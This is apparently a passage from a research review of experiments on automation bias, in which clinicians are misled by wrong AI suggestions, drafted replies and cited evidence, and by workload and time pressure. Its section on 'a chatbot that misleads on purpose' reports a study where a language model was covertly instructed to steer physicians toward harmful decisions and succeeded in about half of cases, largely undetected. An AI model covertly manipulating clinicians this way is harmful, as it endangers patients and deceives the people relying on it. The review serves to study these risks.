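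Even that difference may arise because very experienced radiologists rely less on suggestions, or because they rely on them about as much but are more accurate unaided. There is some evidence that they rely less. When the suggested category was too high, the researchers' score for how strongly it biased the ratings averaged 4.0 in the inexperienced group, 2.4 in the middle group and 1.2 in the very experienced group.

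*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared how the same nine readers interpreted the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had so few readers that one unusually careful or careless person could noticeably change the results.

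Experience helped less in the chest X-ray experiment. Radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses, fewer than physicians from other specialties did. Radiologists with more years of practice were more accurate overall across the eight cases. But neither years of practice nor anything else Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who would be susceptible to the wrong advice.

One analysis found more harm among the best readers. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the British trial in which 50 people read 180 mammogram cases with and without prompts from the R2 ImageChecker. They ranked the readers by skill, defined as the share of cancers a reader recalled minus the share of normal cases recalled, both without prompts. For the 44 less skilled readers, the prompts raised detection of the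 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled, they lowered detection of the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 percentage points, or about 13 of 90 decisions.

This result needs caution because Povyakalo and colleagues searched the data for patterns instead of testing a prediction, and they chose the six best readers by their scores without prompts. Anyone selected for a high score has probably had some good luck and will tend to do worse the next time, with or without prompts. The researchers judged this unlikely to matter because skill was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers detected without prompts. That check is not very reassuring, because the correlation only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08).

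The type of error probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. When the AI puts a false mark on a brain scan, an expert can examine the marked spot. Two of the AI's false alarms were a widening at the base of an artery and an artery that splits and rejoins, both harmless variations that a specialist can learn to recognise. To catch a missing mark, the expert has to search the whole image, and prompts can discourage that search. Wrong BI-RADS categories and chest X-ray diagnoses fall between these cases, because the expert can see the suggestion but may need to make a difficult judgment to refute it.

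Experience also means different things in different studies: skill at the task or familiarity with the tool. A radiologist who has read mammograms for years is better at spotting a wrong answer, but can become less inclined to look for one after months of working with a reliable tool. Goddard cites a 2005 experiment by Bailey in which people monitored an automated system less well as they became familiar with it. None of the experiments with radiologists described here lasted long enough to measure that effect. A senior clinician who has used the same aid daily for years would have both kinds of experience.

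## Experiments in which a language model gives the wrong advice

Older clinical aids put a mark on an image, suggested a category or printed a one-line interpretation. A language model can write a page of reasoning or a complete reply to a patient, and the error may be one sentence in an otherwise good text. To find it, a clinician has to read the whole text closely and check its claims against the patient's record.

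The model's reasons can help clinicians catch wrong advice by giving them more to check, but the reasons may also be false. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a planted error from a trial in Pakistan. The patient was a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI's advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal, and cited an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles. The physicians had never received an electromyogram. The citation therefore gave them a good reason to distrust the advice if they looked for the test, but another reason to believe the diagnosis if they assumed the test existed.

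Omissions are harder to catch because the text may contain no false statement to notice. Suppose a patient describes signs of a blood clot in her leg, and the AI drafts a reply with sensible advice about leg pain but does not tell her to seek urgent care. Her physician can notice the omission only by working out what the reply should have said, which is work the draft was supposed to save. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that failures to recommend a critical test or treatment made up 76.6% of the severely harmful errors in an evaluation of medical AI models.

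Fluent, confident writing might also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A direct test would give some clinicians a wrong diagnosis as a bare label and others the same diagnosis in a well-argued paragraph. None of the experiments below did this, so they measure how clinicians respond to a language model's errors but not how much fluency affects that response.

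Physicians do not seem to discount advice because it comes from AI. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty in a randomised study rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was AI or human. Gaube and colleagues found much the same with written advice on chest X-rays. These adoption rates do not measure how well physicians separate good advice from bad.

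### Physicians trained to use AI

The myasthenia case comes from a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran between June and August 2025 and report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, and could consult conventional references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered the unmodified recommendations, which the researchers describe as error-free. The other half were offered recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six vignettes.

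The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), explains the scoring. For each vignette, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. A participant who accepted the wrong diagnosis could still earn points for sensible alternatives and next steps, so the score does not measure how often participants caught the error.

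Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. The gap is 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues report a difference of 14.0 after using a statistical model to adjust for other influences on the scores. With only 44 people, random assignment can easily leave one group slightly stronger than the other. The adjustment increased the estimate, so the model probably implied that the planted-error group would have scored slightly higher than the other group if both had received the same advice. Either figure supports much the same conclusion, because the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference, 8.3 to 19.7 points, includes the unadjusted gap.

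Accuracy for the top-choice diagnosis was similarly lower with the planted errors, at 76.1% compared with 90.5% with error-free advice. The difference was 14.4 percentage points before adjustment and 18.3 after.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include the three vignettes for which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points, or 28 after adjustment. However, a physician who spotted one planted error might have stopped trusting the good advice as well, in which case some of the gap between the groups came from vignettes without errors.

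Many physicians may also never have seen a planted error. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering flawed advice. The effect on physicians who read it was probably larger.

Because the control group had error-free AI advice, the trial does not show whether physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have with none. If physicians working alone would have averaged 75%, the error-free advice raised their scores by about 10 points, and the flawed advice, which was wrong half of the time, lowered them by less than two. If they would have averaged 85% alone, the error-free advice added nothing to their scores and the flawed advice lowered them by nearly 12 points.

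The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, since everyone took it. It does show that physicians with this training were still vulnerable to automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of a possible remedy.

### Drafted replies to patients

Qazi's participants chose whether to consult the AI, but some physicians now receive patient messages with an AI-drafted reply already attached. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use such tools, and describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians check the drafts.

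Twenty practising primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and edited them before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors:

- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach virus for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

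The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested 20 physicians on four AI-drafted replies that contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error. On average, a physician missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the erroneous drafts unchanged. Only five noticed the error in the most dangerous draft, a reply about a sick child.

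These figures also show that editing a draft is poor evidence of having checked it. If at most nine physicians sent a given draft unchanged and at least 13 missed its error, then at least four edited the draft without correcting the error. A hospital that counted every edited draft as checked would overlook these missed errors.

Biro and colleagues had no comparison group that wrote replies without a draft, so some of the errors might have occurred anyway. The misspelled drug name almost certainly came from the draft, because a physician writing from scratch would be unlikely to misspell it the same way. But some physicians might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach virus without a draft. The miss rates measure how well physicians checked the drafts, and the share of errors that the drafts caused could be considerably smaller.

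Nearly all the physicians had sent at least one reply containing an error, yet after the session 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. A hospital that surveyed its staff after a pilot would probably get equally positive answers. The drafts may still have been helpful, as 95% of the physicians said, because 14 of the 18 had no planted error.

The researchers suggest that this high share of good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. Their experiment cannot test this, because every physician saw the same proportion of errors.

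### Wrong risk estimates for breast lesions

Wrong advice can also affect clinicians' actions more than their conclusions. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested this with 20 radiology residents. A language model wrote 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, and two radiologists checked and edited them. The residents read descriptions of the findings, without images, along with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a statement interpreting it. They then assigned a BI-RADS category and recommended what to do next.

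Each of the 15 cases had two versions, one with an appropriate risk estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of a case, chosen at random. Because every case appeared with both kinds of estimate, differences in difficulty between cases cannot explain the results.

| Residents | Measure | Correct with a right estimate | Correct with a wrong estimate |
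|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (10) | BI-RADS group | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage (10) | Recommended management | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced (10) | BI-RADS group | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced (10) | Recommended management | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For the cancers, the early-stage residents recommended the right management in 23 of 25 decisions when the AI's estimate was correct and in 12 of 25 when it was wrong. The experiment had no condition without AI, so part of that drop comes from losing the help of a correct estimate.

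Across all residents, a wrong estimate lowered accuracy by about 17 points for management and 11 points for the BI-RADS category, though the 11-point drop may be due to chance. Of the residents who chose the correct category despite a wrong estimate, 19.4% still recommended management that followed the estimate. A test that records only the diagnosis would miss this harm. Southern and Arnsten found a similar gap between reading and treatment in their ECG experiment.

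Many residents seem to have sensed that something was wrong. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 when it was right and 2 when it was wrong. The early-stage residents' confidence fell less, from 4 to 3. People evidently sometimes act on advice they doubt. A resident who suspects that a high estimate is wrong may still order a biopsy, because missing a cancer seems worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. But this can't explain why early-stage residents also followed estimates that were too low.

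The advanced residents were almost unaffected by wrong estimates, but this may not hold when clinicians read real images. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even radiologists with more than 15 years of experience were much less accurate after wrong suggestions. One possible reason for the difference is that Dusunceli Atman and colleagues described the findings in words, so a resident who knew what those findings meant could see the evidence against a wrong estimate. A radiologist reading a mammogram first has to recognise the findings. Although a language model produced the estimates, the residents saw a percentage and a short statement, so the experiment is closer to the studies of older aids than to a conversation with a chatbot.

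### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Some medical language models search a library of guidelines and textbooks before answering and show the passages they relied on. Developers hope clinicians will check those passages and catch wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues examined this in their experiment with 46 physicians, using one such system, CORA.

Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each one alone first, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. Before they could keep or change their own answer, they had to rate whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer. The procedure forced a kind of checking that clinicians can skip at work, and the software made this checking easier by highlighting relevant sentences.

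Overall, the physicians kept about 65% of the correct answers that CORA contradicted, but this depended heavily on how they had judged the citations:

| Physician's judgment of the citations | Adopted CORA's correct answer when first wrong | Kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

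Physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they saw no support for it and 35% of the time when they thought they saw support. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can seem to support the advice because it concerns the right disease or drug, even though it lacks the evidence needed to settle the question.

The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations, so the study can't show that a supporting citation makes physicians abandon correct answers. The physicians rated the citations themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. Those already persuaded by the answer may have read the passages generously, in which case their ratings were partly a result of being misled. A randomised experiment could test whether the citation itself has an effect by showing the same wrong answer with a convincing passage, an irrelevant one or none. The figures of 35% and 92% are also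 imprecise, because they are based on 23 and 25 decisions.

The 92% is less impressive because physicians who found no supporting citation tended to keep their own answer whether it was right or wrong. They kept 23 correct answers that CORA contradicted, but also 33 wrong ones that CORA could have corrected, so keeping their own answer was right in only 23 of these 56 disagreements. When they did find a supporting citation, they switched in 108 cases and were right to do so in 93.

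The physicians' judgments of support did help predict whether CORA was right. In disagreements where one side was right, CORA was right 84% of the time when physicians saw support for its answer and 67% of the time when they did not. Even an answer that seemed unsupported was therefore twice as likely to be right as the physician's own. Rejecting every answer without a convincing citation would have protected physicians from some wrong advice, but they would have lost more correct answers than they gained.

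Physicians' resistance to wrong advice could be higher or lower in real use than in this experiment. Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, and seeing those names might have made the passages more persuasive. They also required physicians to rate each passage, while a busy clinician may see that a citation exists and never open it.

### The error rate at which gains and losses cancel

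Average accuracy rose in this experiment because CORA's advice was correct in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in only 92. Chanda and colleagues' counts can be used to estimate how often CORA would have to be wrong for the benefit to disappear.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before | Physician right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 644 | 473 (73.4%) | 577 (89.6%) | +104 |
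| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52.2%) | 31 (33.7%) | −17 |
| All | 736 | 521 (70.8%) | 608 (82.6%) | +87 |

Correct advice produced 110 corrections, but in six cases physicians abandoned a right answer with which CORA agreed, leaving a net gain of 104. Correct advice therefore raised accuracy by 104 ÷ 644, or 16.1 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 17 ÷ 92, or 18.5 points. If *p* is the share of CORA's answers that are wrong, the gains and losses cancel when:

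16.1 × (1 − *p*) = 18.5 × *p*

This gives a break-even error rate of about 47%. CORA's error rate on these questions was 12.5%, so the physicians benefited substantially.

The estimate is rough because so few decisions involved wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues' confidence interval for how often physicians resisted wrong advice would by itself put the break-even rate anywhere between about 39% and 59%. The calculation also assumes that physicians would respond to each answer the same way at any error rate. But they would probably notice if CORA were wrong nearly half the time and start to ignore it, which would reduce both the losses and the gains.

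The harm from wrong advice also depends on which questions receive it. CORA tended to be wrong on hard questions, and physicians had already answered nearly half of those incorrectly, so they had fewer right answers to give up. If the wrong advice had fallen on questions as easy as the ones CORA answered correctly, and physicians had given up right answers at the same rate, it would have lowered their accuracy on those questions by about 26 points instead of 18.5. The break-even rate would then be about 38%. Planting errors in easy cases will therefore make an aid look more harmful than one that errs mostly on cases people also find hard.

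The break-even rate was much lower for Skitka's students, at about one failure in five events. They rarely missed an event without the aid, so its failures could lower their performance much more than its correct messages could raise it. The students also saw the aid's messages together with the event, whereas the physicians answered before seeing the advice.

These figures count every answer equally, although abandoning a correct diagnosis may do more harm than correcting a wrong one does good. If each new error counted three times as much as each correction, CORA's break-even rate would fall to about 20%, still well above its actual error rate.

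Some of the gain could have come from physicians reconsidering their answers, since no group answered twice without CORA. The counts suggest that this contributed little, because none of the 44 decisions in which both the physician and CORA were wrong ended with a correct answer. But these were probably difficult questions, so a second look might have helped more with the others.

The physicians would have done even better by accepting every answer CORA gave. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, five percentage points more often than the physicians were with its help. By the same arithmetic, accepting every answer would have been more accurate up to a CORA error rate of about 24%. Above that rate, the physicians would have been more accurate using their own judgment, because they rejected some of the wrong answers.

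This result shows why resistance to wrong advice is a poor goal on its own, but clinicians still have reason to check. These were exam-style questions with one best answer, and accepting everything gives no protection when an aid fails badly. In the reader study, CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, the most accurate of the four models the researchers compared that a clinic could run on its own computers. With GPT-5 instead, CORA correctly answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions. As models improve, clinicians who override the AI need to get better at telling when it is wrong.

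### A chatbot that misleads on purpose

Accidental errors are scattered across cases, but an AI system could also deliberately steer a clinician towards harmful decisions. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 225 physicians with expertise in neurocritical care on cases from that field. Each physician made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions with help from the same language model in two conditions. The model had instructions to steer them towards correct options in one condition and harmful options in the other. The physicians did not know about the instructions in either condition.

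They made harmful decisions 2% of the time with the helpful version and 49% of the time with the misleading one. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. The share of decisions that were neither correct nor among the harmful targets rose from 15% to 26%, so the misleading version also seems to have caused mistakes it was not designed to cause.

The study had no condition without AI, and comparing the misleading chatbot with a helpful one exaggerates the fall in correct decisions for the same reason as in Qazi's trial. This problem is less serious for the harmful decisions. If the misleading chatbot had little effect, these physicians would choose a harmful option in nearly half of their decisions when working alone, which is hard to believe of people working in their own field.

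Greater clinical experience gave no clear protection, although it did in the breast-imaging simulation. Perhaps experience helps people spot a single wrong number but helps less when a whole conversation steers them towards a mistake, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. The 49% is also not an estimate for ordinary errors, because a model that errs by accident has not been set up to persuade anyone of a particular harmful choice.

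With the misleading version, 190 of the 225 physicians (84%) made at least one harmful decision. The experiment had about 11 targeted decisions per physician across the two conditions. If half of these were with the misleading version, and each carried the same 49% risk, about 97% of physicians would have made at least one harmful decision. The actual share was lower, so some physicians were probably harder to mislead than others, although differences between the cases could also explain part of the gap.

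Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI, while the other 49 did report something unusual. Only two physicians in the experiment reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation.

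## Experiments that vary workload, time pressure and interruptions

The physicians in Qazi's trial had 75 minutes for six written cases, or more than 12 minutes each. A clinician who reviews AI drafts between patients may have two minutes, and a colleague may interrupt her halfway through. Experiments clearly support the expectation that people under such pressure catch fewer errors when they monitor an automated system for failures, but the evidence is mixed for judging a piece of advice.

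### Two explanations for skipped checks

One explanation is divided attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, says that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the work they do by hand draws their attention away from what the software is doing. A nurse preparing an injection while a monitor tracks the patient's heart will look mostly at the syringe, because she has to prepare the injection herself, even if she has not decided that the monitor is reliable.

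The other explanation concerns cost. Checking an output helps only if the output is wrong, the check reveals the error, and catching the error avoids some loss. On this account, a person checks when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance, as she sees it, that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would find the error, *L* is the loss she would avoid, and *c* is the cost of checking.

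Suppose an uncaught error in a discharge letter takes an hour to fix, and a two-minute check finds 80% of errors. If the clinician believes 2% of letters contain an error, she expects a check to save 0.02 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.96 minutes on average, less than the two minutes it takes. If she believes 5% do, she expects it to save 2.4 minutes, so she checks. The break-even error rate is about 4.2%.

Time pressure raises *c*, because two minutes matter more when patients are waiting. If every minute counts double, she will skip the check unless she believes more than 8.3% of letters are wrong. A quicker check would find fewer errors. At an error rate of 5%, a one-minute check that finds 30% of errors saves 0.9 minutes on average, which is less than the minute it takes, even without time pressure.

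Many medical errors do far more harm than an extra hour of paperwork. If an error were as bad as losing 100 hours, the original two-minute check would be worthwhile at an error rate of only 0.04%. A clinician who followed the formula would therefore check dangerous outputs even on a very busy day, provided she could tell which ones were dangerous. But the clinician spends the time checking, while the patient bears most of the harm from an error, so she may check less than the patient would want.

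Both explanations predict more missed errors under a heavy workload, so that result alone can't show which is right. Their predictions differ for a person with one task and plenty of time. She should catch most errors if the problem is competition for attention, but she may still skip tedious checks if the problem is the effort of checking. A lapse of attention could also explain why someone opens the right page and misses the contradiction on it. The effort of checking doesn't explain that mistake, because she has already opened the page.

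### Watching gauges with and without other tasks

The clearest evidence for the attention account comes from experiments in which software runs a task and a person must notice when it fails. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two such experiments, with 40 people in total, using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the multiple-task version, participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored gauges and corrected any that went out of range.

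Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had earlier described this version in more detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. The participants were 24 adults, and each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. For some participants, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes.

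Participants whose software varied soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose software was consistent caught far fewer throughout, although both groups had been equally good at the task by hand. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The group with consistent software improved but did not catch up with the other group.

As the attention account predicts, participants detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, and it no longer mattered whether the software's reliability varied.

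However, the researchers had told participants in the multiple-task version to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the software would handle the gauges. They had also said that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it. Participants who neglected the gauges were therefore partly following instructions. A hospital that introduces an aid to save time gives its staff a similar mixed message.

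Among participants with consistent software, those whose software missed 7 of 16 malfunctions did not differ significantly from those whose software missed 2 of 16. This result fits poorly with the cost account, because the first subgroup had much more reason to watch the gauges. However, if the researchers divided the 24 participants evenly, each subgroup had only six people, so the experiment could have missed a substantial difference.

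Parasuraman and colleagues also ran an experiment in which software took over the competing joystick task. Participants then watched the gauges more accurately, although the benefit faded with practice. Automation can therefore free up attention, though it did not seem to do so for Skitka's students. Those students all had several tasks at once, so her experiment could not show how much the competing tasks contributed to their errors.

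A single monitoring task can also become harder if each reading takes more thought. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, by Lyell and colleagues, describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo that compared displays of raw numbers to gauges with marked danger zones. With raw numbers, people had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading, and they monitored the displays less well.

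### Longer prescriptions and interruptions

Lyell and colleagues also varied workload in their prescribing experiment, which is closer to clinical practice. The medical students worked through short scenarios with three medicines and long ones with eight. The long scenarios also contained more conditions, test results and allergies that might make a medicine unsafe. In some of the short scenarios, the software interrupted the student, who had to calculate a dose while keeping three pieces of information in mind.

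Every scenario included one dangerous prescription. When the alerts were faulty, the software failed to warn about that prescription and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The students made the following errors:

| Scenario | Missed the dangerous prescription, no alerts | Missed it, faulty alerts | Left out the safe medicine, no alerts | Left it out, faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
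| Short with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Long | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, faulty alerts raised commission errors by 65.8 percentage points in the short scenarios, 53.5 in the interrupted ones and 51.7 in the long ones, compared with the scenarios without alerts. The abstract presents these increases as if they were error rates.

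Neither interruptions nor longer scenarios made the bias worse. With faulty alerts, students' rate of commission errors was slightly lower in the long scenarios and about ten points lower when they were interrupted, though both differences could be due to chance. Compared with no alerts, faulty alerts increased these errors less in the long scenarios, partly because students without alerts left out more safe medicines there.

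A ceiling effect might have hidden some of the harm from a heavier workload, because students with faulty alerts already missed 79% of the dangerous prescriptions in the short scenarios. But commission errors did not increase with workload, even though they had more room to rise.

The researchers also suspect that the long scenarios were not hard enough to produce a difference. Without alerts, students missed nearly half of the dangerous prescriptions in both the short and the long scenarios. The interruptions may have been too mild, because students had plenty of time to resume and could see their partly completed orders on the screen. On a ward, by contrast, a doctor may return from an interruption to find another patient's chart open.

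Sample size is also a limitation, because Lyell and colleagues planned the experiment to detect differences of at least 25 percentage points. That threshold is reasonable for the effect of faulty alerts but too high for the additional effect of workload. If the short and long scenarios are treated as separate groups, the rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of length on commission errors runs from a 17-point fall to a 7-point rise. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large increase in commission errors in this setting, but not against a small one.

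### What the students looked up

The software also logged which drug references the students opened. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) used these logs to examine how students checked prescriptions in the scenarios without interruptions. The references contained enough information to identify every planted error.

| Medicine and software | Opened the relevant reference | Error after opening it | Error without opening it |
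|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine, no alerts | 113 of 240 (47%) | 35% | 58% |
| Dangerous medicine, faulty software gave no warning | 37 of 240 (15%) | 46% | 83% |
| Safe medicine, false alarm | 111 of 227 (49%) | 46% | 83% |

Students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine about a third as often when they had faulty alerts as when they had no alerts. They had no time limit and no other task, so competing demands can't explain the drop. It can be explained if students weigh the effort of looking up a medicine against the likely benefit, because a student who trusts the software to flag danger will think an unflagged medicine is less likely to be dangerous and therefore less worth looking up.

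The students who made errors after opening the right reference are harder to explain. They made 17 of the 185 omission errors with faulty alerts and 51 of the 147 commission errors. Lyell and colleagues compare them to people who look without seeing, like the students in Manzey's experiments. But 35% of students who opened the right reference without any alerts also missed the dangerous prescription, and some of them may not have understood the reference's relevance to the patient. The rate with faulty alerts was 11 points higher, but it comes from only 37 cases.

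Students who opened references may already have been more careful or knowledgeable, so the difference in errors does not measure the benefit of looking something up. Lyell and colleagues still think reduced checking very likely caused some of the errors, which seems reasonable because the references contained the information needed to avoid them.

Students checked each medicine less closely when the list was longer. In scenarios where they opened at least one reference, they spent about 34% of their time reading references when the scenario was short (three medicines) and 20% when it was long (eight medicines). Applying those shares to the median completion times gives roughly 55 seconds of reading in short scenarios and 63 in long ones, or about 18 and 8 seconds per medicine. These estimates are rough because the times and percentages come from somewhat different sets of scenarios.

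The long scenarios therefore affected checking but did not measurably affect errors. Perhaps eight seconds was enough for students who knew what to look for, while the others would have missed the problem anyway. The students may also have skimmed the harmless references and spent most of their time on the ones that mattered.

Lyell and colleagues also summarise their 2018 analysis of cognitive load, the mental effort the task demanded of each student. Students who made omission errors experienced significantly lower loads than those who did not, and there was no difference for commission errors. If overload caused automation bias, the students who made errors should have experienced higher loads. One plausible reason for the result is that checking takes effort, so students who relied on the software had an easier time. A hospital could therefore find that the staff who report the lightest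 workload check least.

### Harder cases in general practice

Goddard planned to test time pressure in the experiment with general practitioners that she and two colleagues published in 2014. She had to drop that part because her first round of recruitment produced only one participant. The final experiment varied the difficulty of the cases but not the time available.

Twenty-six GPs each prescribed for 20 written cases, saw advice from a simulated decision aid, and could then change their answer. The advice was wrong in three medium-difficulty and three hard cases, chosen at random for each GP. The share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it, but the GPs changed a correct prescription to an incorrect one in 27 of the 156 decisions with wrong advice.

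Those 27 errors are 17% of the decisions. If the GPs were initially right in about half of those decisions, as they were overall, they abandoned about a third of their correct answers. Physicians who saw CORA's wrong answers abandoned theirs at a similar rate.

The GPs were less accurate and less confident on the hard cases, but they did not make significantly more switching errors on them. This may be partly because they had fewer correct answers to lose. Suppose they were initially right on 60% of medium cases and 40% of hard ones, and abandoned 30% and 45% of those correct answers, respectively. Switching errors would then occur in 18% of decisions at both difficulty levels, even though the GPs were easier to mislead on the hard cases. A test of difficulty should therefore report the share of initially correct answers that people abandon, as well as the number of switching errors.

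*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) found a clearer effect of difficulty in a simpler task, categorising shapes. The researchers reported that when the task was hard, participants were more likely to seek automated help and were more influenced by it. This could be sensible, since people need more help with hard tasks, but it also exposes them to more harm if the aid is unreliable.

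### Ten seconds to judge a slide

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They judged 20 images on their own and then, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI's errors were natural rather than planted, and it performed well on about half of the images.

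To count switching errors, the researchers set a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common genetic test. They counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of the threshold as the true value. Participants made 19 switching errors in 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it, or about 7% in both conditions.

Instead, the countdown seemed to make the errors larger. In the estimates that counted as switching errors, participants were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Larger errors matter if they lead to worse decisions, though for the genetic test it mainly matters whether an estimate is above or below 25%.

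Neither result is precise. With 280 estimates per condition, the true rate of switching errors could be about four points higher or lower with the countdown, which is a lot compared with 7%. Reliably detecting an increase from 7% to 10% would take roughly 1,350 estimates per condition, and more if some participants are much easier to mislead than others. The difference in error size is suggestive at best, because it is based on 19 estimates in each condition and has a rough 95% confidence interval from 4 points smaller to 21 points larger.

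There is better evidence that the participants relied more on the AI under time pressure. For each image, the researchers compared the participant's final estimate with the AI's estimate and with the participant's own earlier one:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

A participant who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance score of 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference.

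However, the score is the same whether a participant moves toward the AI's advice or away from it. If the participant in the example had moved away and ended at 10%, she would still have scored 0.25. Ordinary inconsistency between two estimates made weeks apart can therefore look like reliance, and people are probably less consistent when rushed.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, largely answers this objection. It statistically models each final estimate as a weighted average of the participant's first estimate and the AI's, so it takes direction into account. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the participant's own, and its influence grew under time pressure. The researchers call this anchoring, or giving too much weight to information one has seen.

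But giving more weight to the AI can be reasonable. Without AI, the countdown increased the participants' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points, so they had some reason to trust themselves less. With AI, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The AI reduced the average error in both conditions, and relying on it more may have limited the damage from rushing, although the same reliance does harm when the AI is badly wrong.

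The yes-or-no results look less favourable to the AI. When the AI's estimate and a participant's were on opposite sides of 25%, participants switched from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. An aid can therefore bring estimates closer to the truth on average while causing more mistakes around the threshold that determines the next step.

The countdown may also have been too mild. Rosbach and colleagues chose this task because pathologists normally make such estimates quickly, so ten seconds may have been enough for many images. They also note that real deadlines come from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit on each one. A pathologist with a full tray can take longer over a difficult slide by rushing an easy one, which a countdown for each image does not allow.

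### Time limits in other tasks

Research on face matching suggests that a time limit has little effect until it is very tight. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people were about 60% accurate when they saw the faces for 0.2 seconds, but nearly 90% accurate with either two seconds or no limit. A modest time limit may therefore show no effect even if a stricter one would do serious harm. The 2025 study's main finding, as its title states, is that time pressure increased reliance on automation.

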